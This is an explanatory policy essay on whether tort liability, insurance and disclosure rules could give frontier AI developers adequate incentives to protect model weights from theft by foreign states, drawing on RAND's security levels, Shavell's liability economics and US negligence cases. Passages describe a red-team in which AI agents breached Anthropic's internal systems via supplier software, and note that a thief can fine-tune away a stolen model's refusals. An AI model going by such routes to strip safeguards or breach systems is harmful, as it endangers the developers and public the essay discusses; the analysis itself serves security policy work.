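# Liability, insurance and disclosure as alternatives to security mandates for frontier AI developers

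## Why might a developer protect its models too little against foreign states?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Training produces a very large file of learned numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who copies that file can run and alter the model without the developer's help. People who work on AI policy worry that a state attacker (a government's intelligence or military service, or a group working for one) will steal the weights of a model that could help the attacker break into computer systems, build weapons or overtake its rivals.

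One response is to write security requirements into law. Another is to let developers choose their own defences but change their incentives, by making them pay for harm done with a stolen model, having insurers price the risk, or requiring them to disclose how they protect their systems and when those protections have failed. Either response makes sense only if developers would otherwise protect their models too little, and not everyone accepts that they would.

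### What a thief gets

A language model processes text through a long series of simple calculations. The architecture is the arrangement of those calculations, and the weights are the many billions of numbers used in them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well, and the finished weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. A model run from a copy of the weights gives the same answers as the original. Because copying leaves the original in place, the developer may not notice it has happened.

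*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why stealing a frontier model is so much cheaper than rebuilding it. Rebuilding a model from nothing takes the training data, the improvements in method and a great deal of computing power. RAND quotes estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of that period. Running a stolen model takes the architecture and enough computing power to generate text, which then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers have to know it, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

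Frontier developers mostly sell access to their best models without handing over the weights. Customers use a website or programming interface to send text to a model on the developer's servers. Much of the protection against harm depends on this arrangement, because it lets the developer filter dangerous requests, search logs for abuse and close accounts. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes the model from the system around it, which includes the interface and the safety filters. A thief who takes the weights gets the model without that system. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but the thief can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on new examples.

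Attackers can misuse a hosted model too, but the developer then has a chance of catching them. In November 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations, as Chowdhary recalls in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Anthropic could detect this because the hackers were using its service. It could not monitor or recall a copy running in a foreign data centre. By early 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

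### Five levels of protection

How secure a model is depends on who is trying to steal it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each. It then built a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system's level depends on the strongest attacker it would probably stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The example given for SL5 comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a later attempt to specify concrete controls for that level.

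| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and indiscriminate mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying harder, two independent layers of defence |
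| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Facilities, hardware and workforce that take years to plan |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is how badly a state wants a particular model, since the same agencies may be behind the attack at both levels. According to RAND, the leading agencies can run more than 100 standard operations a year. Top-priority operations are rare even for the most advanced states, because each needs a dedicated team that tailors its research to one target. *Threat Model*, the part of the SL5 standard on adversaries, compares such an operation to 1,000 specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of anything public. A developer that aims for SL5 has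 to assume that some government considers its model worth that effort.

### How well developers protect weights now

In 2024 RAND judged that adequate security might soon require much more investment than developers were then on course to make. Written security commitments have since become common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the evaluation organisation METR, lists measures to keep unauthorised people away from model weights among the elements they share.

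Some developers say openly which attackers they do not expect to stop. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a security standard, ASL-3, that was meant to defeat most attempts to steal weights. The standard did not cover state-sponsored programmes that target the company specifically, for instance through novel chains of attack or compromised insiders, nor did it cover about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind promised SL5, though DeepMind's framework at that time went somewhat further on paper. It recommended roughly SL4 for the stage at which AI does AI research with humans largely out of the loop, and roughly SL3 for systems slightly below that.

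The most recent public assessment, the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, places frontier companies at about SL3, which is enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not nation-states. Few readers can check this outside judgment, because developers keep the details of their defences confidential, often with good reason. But it agrees with what Anthropic has written about the scope of its own defences, and with the timetable of the SL5 standard, whose drafters hope for nation-state-level security by 2028 or 2029. The essay also lists lapses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026 unauthorised users used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. Reaching a model on its developer's servers is a smaller breach than copying the weights, since the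 developer can cut the intruder off.

Two events in October 2026 brought the subject into the news. In the first, Cathedral, a security start-up founded a few months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to test Anthropic's security under Anthropic's programme for outside testers. According to Chowdhary, the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales and personnel in less than 12 hours. They reached pay and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. A Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that they also reached some business contact details of customers and partners, and basic account records. Anthropic says that the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

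The two companies disagree about what the episode means, and each has a commercial interest in its own reading. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, called it a warning to American business. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. According to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026), Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post*, thought that the problem was real and common to many firms, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. None of this shows that Cathedral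 could have reached the model weights. But a young company using automated tools did reach internal discussion of unreleased work, and a state attacker could have kept that access secret.

In the other event, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, where OpenAI staff found it on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. It had been there for about two days and its contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays the Justice Department's announcement. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint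 does not give a purpose for the recordings, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. Both routes were already on RAND's list of 38, which includes suppliers' software, eavesdropping and the planting of portable devices.

### Whose loss a theft is

Theft of its model weights would hurt a developer considerably. Rivals might learn its trade secrets, its lead might shrink, customers might leave, and it would have to pay for the investigation and repairs. The theft could also cause external harm, meaning harm to others, such as patients of a hospital that someone hacks with the stolen model, the public if the model helps a group make a weapon, or a country whose adversary gains a military advantage. Other developers can suffer too, since a foreign competitor that obtains one company's model narrows the gap with all of them. RAND similarly distinguishes the commercial motive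 for securing models, which has always existed, from a newer one, the security of the broader public.

A developer's losses from a model theft don't necessarily grow with the harm to others. The developer still has the model and can keep selling it. An intelligence service that uses its copy in secret takes no customers away, so the developer may lose little in the case that worries governments most. A model also loses commercial value as newer ones come out, but one that nobody would pay for can still write malicious code for whoever holds it.

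A company will compare the price of another layer of defence with the losses the company itself would avoid. It will count harm to outsiders only if someone makes it bear that harm, or if its managers care about the harm for its own sake. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect a firm that ignores it to take too little care.

Competition also discourages strong protection, which takes time as well as money. At SL3 a developer cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and makes the rest work through restrictive interfaces. At SL4 it isolates the storage and limits how fast anything can leave. These restrictions probably slow researchers down. A developer that accepts the delay alone falls behind its rivals, even if all of them would accept it provided the others did. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues,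 2025) names competitive pressure as one reason to doubt that self-regulation is adequate. It also examines seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and finds that the overseers set them up in the belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Because this finding concerns the overseers' beliefs, it is weaker evidence of what the firms would have spent on their own.

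Developers have even less commercial motive to protect their models when thefts stay secret. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that never learns of a theft faces no scandal or angry customers, and may assume that its defences work.

The opposing argument is that developers don't need to be told to guard their weights, which embody most of what they have spent on data, research and computing. Few businesses keep so much of their value in one file. The events of October give this view some support. By Anthropic's account, its own software resisted the attack for days and its monitoring detected part of the intrusion, and OpenAI found the recorder quickly. Developers may also fall short of SL5 more because it is hard to reach than because they are unwilling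 to spend. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly stringent requirements could limit innovation, raise barriers for small firms and harm American competitiveness.

These points are strongest for criminals and industrial spies, who would sell the model or compete with it, and from whom the developer has the most to lose. They are weaker for the most capable foreign states. The measures that separate SL3 from SL5 are presumably the most expensive and disruptive, and much of their benefit goes to people who do not pay for them. Even a company that valued its weights above everything else it owned could reasonably stop short of SL5 if it considered only its own losses. No public figures on developers' security spending settle how far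 short it would stop.

### The mandate and three alternatives

A security mandate legally requires developers to have specified protections, and an authority checks compliance and penalises those that fall short. In the strictest approach that Mitch and colleagues compare, Congress would pass a law covering all developers of high-risk models, partly to protect against nation-state attackers. Officials would approve each company's security plan, inspect its premises and run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. Companies that fell short would face graduated penalties, up to the suspension of their operations.

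Liability for stolen models would let people outside the developer claim compensation from it when a thief uses its weights to harm them. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Payment comes after the harm, but the prospect of it is supposed to make the developer spend more on security beforehand. The developer chooses its own defences because the law does not specify them in advance.

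Insurance moves a risk to a company that accepts it for a fee. A policy may cover the developer's own losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach, the claims that other people bring against it, or both. The law may require developers to buy insurance or leave the choice to them. Insurance can affect security through underwriting, in which the insurer assesses a risk to decide whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. An insurer that expects to pay for thefts can charge a careless developer more, require particular safeguards before it signs, or refuse to cover the developer.

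Disclosure rules require a developer to share information but let it choose its own level of protection. Practice disclosure means telling the public or an authority how the company protects its systems, for example by publishing a security policy and reporting whether it has kept to it. Incident reporting means telling them about a breach or another serious event, usually within a fixed number of hours or days. Customers, investors and officials can then respond, and other developers can look for the same intruder in their own systems.

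## When does the prospect of paying for harm lead to adequate security?

Liability is meant to make a developer consider the harm that a theft does to other people. Economists have studied this idea since the early 1970s, mostly as it applies to car crashes, explosives and pollution, and much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School.

### The basic model

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) starts with the simple case of a company that spends x on care. The probability of an accident is p(x) and the harm if one happens is h, so the total cost to society is x + p(x)h, the spending plus the expected harm. Each further dollar of care lowers the probability by less than the one before. Society does best if the company stops at x*, the level of spending beyond which another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

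Under strict liability, the company pays for its care and also pays h whenever an accident happens. Its expected costs are then x + p(x)h, the same as society's, so it minimizes them by choosing x*. Under negligence, a court decides how much care was due. If the court settles on x*, the company has to compensate victims only if it spent less than that, so it again chooses x*. A court applying strict liability needs to know only how large the harm was. Under negligence, it also has to work out what care would have been reasonable, which is hard when the thief is a foreign intelligence service.

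Both results depend on the company expecting to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, considers what happens when it does not, and bases the choice between liability and safety rules on four factors: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run. Running costs generally favour liability, because courts have nothing to do until someone is harmed. Knowledge usually favours it too, because a company knows its own operations better than an official does. This is less clear for theft by states, because a developer knows its own servers but intelligence agencies may know much more about who is trying to get into them.

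The other two considerations favour regulation whenever a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or could cause harm without anyone suing. Shavell thought that societies broadly follow this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two formally. It finds that regulators err because they know too little and that liability falls short because some companies escape suit or cannot pay, so using both is generally better than relying on one.

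### One security programme, worked through

The same reasoning applies to a single decision. Suppose a strictly liable developer is considering a security programme. On financial grounds alone, it should go ahead if:

fall in theft probability × (own loss + q × the smaller of external harm and what it can pay) > cost of the programme

Here q is the chance that a theft ends in payment to the victims. For that to happen, someone must discover the theft, the victims must trace their harm to it, and their claim must succeed.

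In this illustration, the programme costs $2 billion and cuts the risk of theft from 20% to 5%. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $100 billion. The programme is therefore worth 15% of $105 billion, or $15.75 billion, to society as a whole, which is almost eight times its cost. The table shows what it is worth to the developer.

| Situation | Expected gain to the developer | Does it buy the programme? |
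|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0.75bn | No |
| Every theft leads to full payment | $15.75bn | Yes |
| q is 20% and the developer can pay everything | $3.75bn | Yes |
| q is 20% and the developer can pay $50bn | $2.25bn | Yes |
| q is 5% and the developer can pay everything | $1.5bn | No |
| q is 5% and the developer can pay $50bn | $1.125bn | No |

The developer breaks even when q is 8.3%, or 16.7% if it can pay only $50 billion. If q is below the break-even value, it rejects a programme that would greatly benefit society.

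Even at low values of q, liability increases what the developer would pay for security. With no liability, it would pay up to $0.75 billion for this reduction in risk, and with q at 5% it would pay up to $1.5 billion. It would therefore buy more of the cheaper defences but still not the expensive ones, which probably include those needed against the most capable states.

The $5 billion loss figure may also be too high for a theft that stays secret. If the developer's own loss were $1 billion, q would have to reach 12.3% before the programme paid for itself. Liability must therefore provide more of the incentive when the developer has less reason of its own to act.

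### When the developer cannot pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay everything a court might order it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 of harm has no effect on how careful they are. Such a company may take too little care, and may also take up activities it ought to avoid. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose no more than its assets. In his model, a strictly liable company with very few assets takes no care, and above that level care rises with wealth.

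The problem gets worse when harm is rare and extreme. Suppose that in the example nine thefts out of ten harm nobody, and the tenth leads to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The average harm per theft is still $100 billion, but a developer that can pay $50 billion now expects to pay only $5 billion per theft on average, even if every claim succeeds. The programme is worth $1.5 billion to it, so it doesn't buy. If every theft did $100 billion of harm and the developer were again certain to pay, the programme would be worth $8.25 billion to it. Liability therefore gives developers the least incentive to prevent the thefts that matter most to a government worried mainly about catastrophes.

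How much a developer could pay is uncertain. A developer owned by a company as large as Google could pay far more than an independent start-up. A high market value also overstates what victims could collect, since much of it depends on future profits and on employees who might leave after a disaster. Courts may not make the developer pay for all the harm either. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that judges sometimes find ways to limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider enormous liability unfair or bad for society.

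Shavell found that negligence suffers less from this problem than strict liability. Under strict liability, greater care only makes a company's payments less likely, whereas a company that meets the negligence standard pays nothing. In the example, if a court would treat buying the programme as reasonable care, the developer avoids its entire expected payment on a 20% risk of theft by buying it. The break-even value of q then drops from 8.3% to 6.25%, or from 16.7% to 12.5% if the developer can pay only $50 billion. At a q of 5%, the developer would still not buy the programme.

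Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, uses a similar argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to defend negligence as the main liability rule for AI developers. He describes a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to prefer the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, it might avoid liability by choosing the safer one. He adds that a general counsel can use this to argue for precautions inside the company.

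In Ramakrishnan's more detailed example, a developer worth $5 billion faces a possible $200 billion harm. It can cut the risk from 2% to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million, or to 0.1% for $200 million. Under strict liability it stops at the $10 million option, because the next one costs another $40 million and reduces its expected loss by only 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million. He expects negligence to give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two stronger options, depending on how closely courts reward each improvement.

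This holds for the $50 million option if a court would accept it as reasonable care. The developer would then pay $50 million in all, compared with $60 million for the $10 million option once the expected payment to victims is included. It does not hold for the $200 million option. With the $10 million option, the developer expects to pay victims at most $50 million, so no pattern of verdicts could make it worth spending another $190 million to avoid that, even if a theft might ruin the company. Society would still benefit from the stronger security, since moving from the $50 million option to the $200 million option costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm.

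In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) challenge the view that negligence generally copes better with insolvency and with victims who don't sue. They also challenge the assumption that these two problems weaken prevention in the same way. In the model used here, they clearly differ in how they respond to higher damages.

### Can higher damages make up for thefts that nobody pays for?

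If the only problem is that some companies escape liability, courts can in theory correct for it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award more than the harm done if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should be the harm divided by q, the probability that the injurer is held liable. A company that pays for one harmful event in twenty should pay twenty times the harm when it does pay, so that its expected payment equals the harm it causes. Jeremy Bentham set out a version of this idea in the early nineteenth century.

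With q at 5% and harm at $100 billion, this rule produces damages of $2 trillion. A developer able to pay that would have the full $15.75 billion incentive to buy the programme. The larger award makes no difference to a developer that can pay only $50 billion, because ordinary damages of $100 billion would already take everything it has. It expects to pay 5% of $50 billion under either rule, so the programme remains worth $1.125 billion to it.

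The multiplier works fully only if the company can pay the harm divided by q, which is realistic for smaller harms. If criminals used a stolen model to do $1 billion of damage and q were 5%, the award would be $20 billion, which a large developer might survive. A smaller multiplier can also help when the developer can't pay the full amount. In the earlier example, with q at 5%, a developer that could pay $167 billion would buy the programme if courts raised the award that high. But as the harm grows or the thief becomes harder to detect, the required sum soon exceeds what any developer could pay.

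Polinsky and Shavell also question punishing companies this way because the payment often falls on shareholders and customers, while the employees at fault may suffer no more than they would have anyway. A theft could come to light years after the managers who set the security budget had left.

A tax would avoid the need to discover the theft and most of the problem of developers being unable to pay. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 whose pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm couldn't pay for the harm, but it could pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm. The developer in the earlier example would owe $20 billion without the programme (20% of $100 billion) and $5 billion with it, so a developer with $50 billion could pay and would want the programme. But officials would have to estimate each developer's risk of theft and the harm that would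 follow. Officials who could do that with any confidence would also know much of what they need to write a security mandate.

### How often would a theft lead to payment?

No one can measure q for thefts of model weights, because undiscovered thefts aren't counted. But q is a product of several probabilities, so it can be low even if none of them is close to zero. If someone discovers half of all thefts, victims trace the harm in a fifth of those cases, and half of their claims succeed, q is 5%.

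Known state operations suggest that discovery can be slow and depend on luck. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to network software made by the American company SolarWinds. Thousands of organisations, including US government departments, installed the updates. The security company FireEye exposed the operation about nine months later, while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years.

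A 2023 case at Microsoft is closer to a theft of weights, because it also involved a secret file that an attacker could copy and use elsewhere. Chinese hackers obtained a key that let them forge login credentials, and used it to read the email of senior US officials. The State Department noticed unusual activity and told Microsoft, which had not detected the intrusion itself. A federal review board found in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key.

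These cases include only operations that somebody eventually found, so they give too favourable a picture of detection. RAND's interviews with national security experts suggest the same. Discovery is far more likely when a criminal demands a ransom or sells a stolen model online, so liability should work better against that kind of theft.

Even after a theft is discovered, someone seeking compensation must link their harm to the stolen model. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. The developer has no logs of what a thief does with a stolen copy. Even if the state behind an attack were identified, victims would need evidence that the attackers used this particular model and couldn't have done the same damage without it. The latter would be hard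 to show, since a capable intelligence agency has its own hackers and probably other models. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax the proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless, which would raise q if they did the same here.

Some of the harm gives nobody a legal claim. If a rival state uses a stolen model to improve its weapons or intelligence work, a whole country may be less safe even though no individual has an injury to sue over. Van der Merwe and colleagues make this point about other harms to society, such as damage to elections, and add that harm spread over many victims or several jurisdictions is hard to litigate. If victims could claim only $40 billion of the $100 billion in the example, q would have to be almost 21% before the developer bought the programme.

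q may be higher in a catastrophe, because an attack that killed many people would bring in investigators with large budgets and access to intelligence, and governments would be under pressure to explain it. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds hack about four months after its discovery. But agencies sometimes keep what they know secret to protect their sources, so I would not rely too heavily on this. Even if q is higher in a catastrophe, that is also when the developer is least able to pay.

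### Would a developer look for thefts?

So far q has been taken as given, but in practice the developer affects it by deciding how closely to watch access to its weights, how long to keep the records, and how hard to investigate an unusual data transfer. A developer that looks carefully will find more thefts and create evidence that victims can use against it.

Liability can discourage companies from looking for risks, which Ramakrishnan regards as a serious flaw in relying on it. Companies that make dangerous products already have a commercial reason not to look, because bad findings damage their reputation. Lawsuits can give them another, because a record of a known danger helps victims show what caused their injuries. It is also evidence that the company knew, which can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Lawyers know this pattern from toxic chemical cases. Ramakrishnan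 thinks it may be worse for AI, because makers of other dangerous products often face regulators who can require them to test and disclose.

He mainly discusses developers who test their models for dangerous behaviour, but his argument also applies to theft. Suppose the developer in the example has not bought the $2 billion programme and faces a 20% risk of theft, with q at 5%. It could install a monitoring system that stops some intruders before they copy the weights, reducing the risk of theft to 12%. The system would also record the thefts it failed to stop, raising q to 15%. The system's cost is ignored here.

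With no liability, the system saves the developer 8% of $5 billion, or $0.4 billion. Under strict liability, the system raises the developer's expected loss from $2 billion to $2.4 billion, because the developer expects to pay victims $15 billion per theft instead of $5 billion. The developer is then better off without the system, even though it would spare society $8.4 billion of expected harm. Monitoring that tripled q would have to cut the risk of theft by more than half for this developer to gain from it.

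A negligence rule can reverse the result. If a court treated the monitoring as reasonable care, a developer that installed it would owe victims nothing, and its expected loss would fall from $2 billion to $0.6 billion. Ramakrishnan accepts that a company can point to its own diligence in court. The incentive to monitor depends on how confident the developer is that a judge or jury will give it credit for that diligence. If it expects them to focus mainly on warnings it failed to act on, it has reason to collect fewer warnings.

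Ramakrishnan argues that developers would still have reason to avoid creating evidence under strict liability. Victims would no longer need to show that the developer was careless, so it would have less reason to avoid creating evidence of carelessness. But that evidence would still matter for punitive damages, and evidence about causation would be even more damaging to the company. In his example, a developer that publishes a model's weights makes it hard for victims of a later attack to show which model the attacker used, while one that keeps the model on its own servers has logs. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier choice. Negligence does too, but under negligence the developer must also consider that a court may hold the choice against it. The same applies when a developer decides how detailed to make its records of access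 to the weights.

The strongest reason to think developers would still look for intruders is that finding one early may save the weights, whereas finding a danger in a finished product mostly brings expense. The detections at Anthropic and OpenAI in October fit this view. However, neither company was facing claims from people harmed with a stolen model, so these cases don't show how developers would behave if finding a theft could cost them billions. Ramakrishnan grants that it would be wrong to treat AI companies as purely selfish, but sees no good reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

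Lawsuits can also expose what a company would rather keep private, because victims who must prove negligence have a reason to investigate its internal decisions. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they have to pay. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, has alleged in its suit that OpenAI rushed out a model over the objections of its safety staff. The family knew that Adam had used the chatbot, but people harmed with a secretly copied model may not know whom to sue, and without a lawsuit they cannot examine the developer's records.

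Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts need the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly. For theft, those experts would have to see the developer's access records and alerts while the developer still believed nothing had gone wrong.

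## Could a developer be held liable today for what a thief does with its model?

Suppose that hackers working for a foreign government steal a model's weights and use them to break into an American hospital's computers, and a patient dies when the monitors fail. Foreign governments are usually immune from lawsuits in American courts, so the patient's family sues the developer. No statute was written for such a claim, so the family would rely on negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the death, and that the death is a kind of harm that courts compensate.

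Courts have yet to rule on liability for harm done with stolen model weights. The first tort suits against AI developers mostly concern what chatbots told vulnerable users. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases in which thieves took other dangerous things, such as anthrax, dynamite, guns and heavy vehicles.

### Does the developer owe anything to strangers?

Robertson describes defendants' two standard arguments in these cases in *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*. One is that nobody has a general duty to take active steps to protect other people. The other is that a criminal's deliberate act breaks the connection between the defendant's carelessness and the harm.

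Ramakrishnan thinks a thief's crime should not usually shield a careless developer from liability. American courts recognise a general duty to take reasonable care when one's own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, including the risk of making someone else's crime possible. Judges sometimes make an exception for crimes by third parties, but they often decline to do so when the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant and severe harm was easy to foresee. Ramakrishnan would apply the ordinary law of negligence to two hypothetical cases. In the first, a developer protects a stored model poorly against its own staff, and one of them steals it and uses it to kill many people. In the second, a foreign adversary intercepts a model on its way to a government body for classified testing. OpenAI representatives, with armed security, have already carried the weights of the company's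 o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

He relies mainly on the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Stevens* (2008). In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax to people in Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Boca Raton, inhaled the bacteria and died. His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the strain came from an army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, that samples had been missing there since at least 1992, and that the defendants had failed to secure the material properly. The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unidentified thief. The court held, by four votes to one, that a laboratory handling ultrahazardous materials owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to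 keep others from intercepting and spreading them.

Florida courts ask whether a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, and they require more care as the risk grows. The judges saw the anthrax case as one of active conduct, because the government had created a new danger by choosing to work with anthrax, so the usual reluctance to make people rescue strangers did not apply. They also stressed that potential victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the anthrax was loose. A developer that trains a model capable of serious attacks and then stores it is in much the same position.

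The judges assumed that Mrs Stevens's allegations were true and decided only that her case could proceed. Their ruling concerns Florida law, so courts elsewhere need not follow it. The dissenting judge, Justice Wells, would have applied strict liability instead of negligence, but only for people the laboratory should have recognised as likely to be harmed, which excludes the general public.

A developer would also argue that a language model is nothing like anthrax, since most customers use it for ordinary work. That might persuade a judge if the stolen model were an ordinary chatbot. The argument would be much harder to make for a model that the developer had kept from the public because of its hacking ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

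### Does the thief's crime end the developer's responsibility?

Lawyers call a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability a superseding cause. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law, covers crimes by others in section 449. Someone else's act, even a crime, does not free the defendant if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent. This rule fits stored weights closely, because the reason to guard them is that someone might steal and misuse them. If theft and misuse excused the developer, carelessness in guarding the weights would never have legal consequences.

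The California Supreme Court applied the rule in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955). A construction firm had left a 26-ton bulldozer on a mesa in San Diego without an effective lock. Three young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it, pointed it towards a canyon and abandoned it. The bulldozer crossed a freeway and went through a house, seriously injuring the people inside. The court held that the firm had a duty to keep intruders from operating the machine, and that the young men's deliberate wrongdoing did not excuse the firm.

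California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433* (2025), requires a defendant who blames a criminal to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit that type of act. Frontier developers would find this difficult to prove, because several have published policies that discuss attempts by foreign states to steal their models.

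The family wouldn't need to know who the thief was. Mrs Stevens sued before anyone had identified the sender of the letters. In a 1964 case about a stolen truck, the California Supreme Court found that the people responsible for the truck owed a duty to the crash victims, although the police had never caught the thief.

### When have courts refused such claims?

Judges can be reluctant to hold owners liable for what thieves do, as cases about stolen cars show. In California, an owner who leaves the key in the ignition usually owes nothing to the people a thief runs over. The owner can be liable in special circumstances, which the California Court of Appeal found in *Carrera v. Maurice J. Sopp & Son* (2009). A man released on parole that day walked through a repair yard's open gate, took a tow truck with its key in the ignition and drove it through a crowded bus stop about a mile away, killing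 three people. The court held that the yard owed the victims a duty because the truck was powerful and difficult to drive safely, the city had the highest rate of vehicle theft in the country, and removing the key or closing the gate would have taken very little effort or expense. It distinguished earlier cases in which the injury came two days or a week after the theft. *Understanding the 'special circumstances' doctrine in stolen vehicle injury cases* (Daily Journal, 2025) describes a more recent case in which a California court found no such circumstances after a teenager stole keys from a body shop and crashed a rental car.

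Maryland's highest court took a narrower view of duty in *Valentine v. On Target* (1999). Two thieves took several handguns from a shop, and ten weeks later an unknown person used one of them to murder Joanne Valentine outside her home. Judge Karwacki wrote that the shop could not owe a duty to the world at large, because the people it would have to protect were an indeterminate class. He also noted that the complaint gave no reason why the shop should have expected a theft, whereas the organisers of a gun show in an Ohio case had known of earlier thefts. A judge on Maryland's intermediate appeal court had already pointed to the lack of any link between the thieves and the killer. According to a law review note on the case, *Valentine v. On Target, Inc*, the court thought that such an open-ended duty would amount to regulating the gun market, which was the legislature's job.

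The most troubling precedent for the hospital patient's family is the Indiana Supreme Court's *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co., Inc.* (1981), because the stolen goods were so plainly dangerous. Thieves stole about forty sticks of dynamite from a company's store in Kentucky. Three weeks later and a hundred miles away, an explosion at a house in Indiana killed a twelve-year-old boy and injured his father and brother. A government chemist found that the residue matched the company's dynamite. The judges assumed that the company had stored it negligently, but held that the theft, transport, preparation and bombing together were a superseding cause, so the company was not liable. They cited the time and distance involved and the company's prompt report of the theft. They limited the ruling to its facts and refused to say that theft always excuses careless storage. The dissenting judge thought a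 jury should decide, because people who steal dynamite are likely to use it dangerously.

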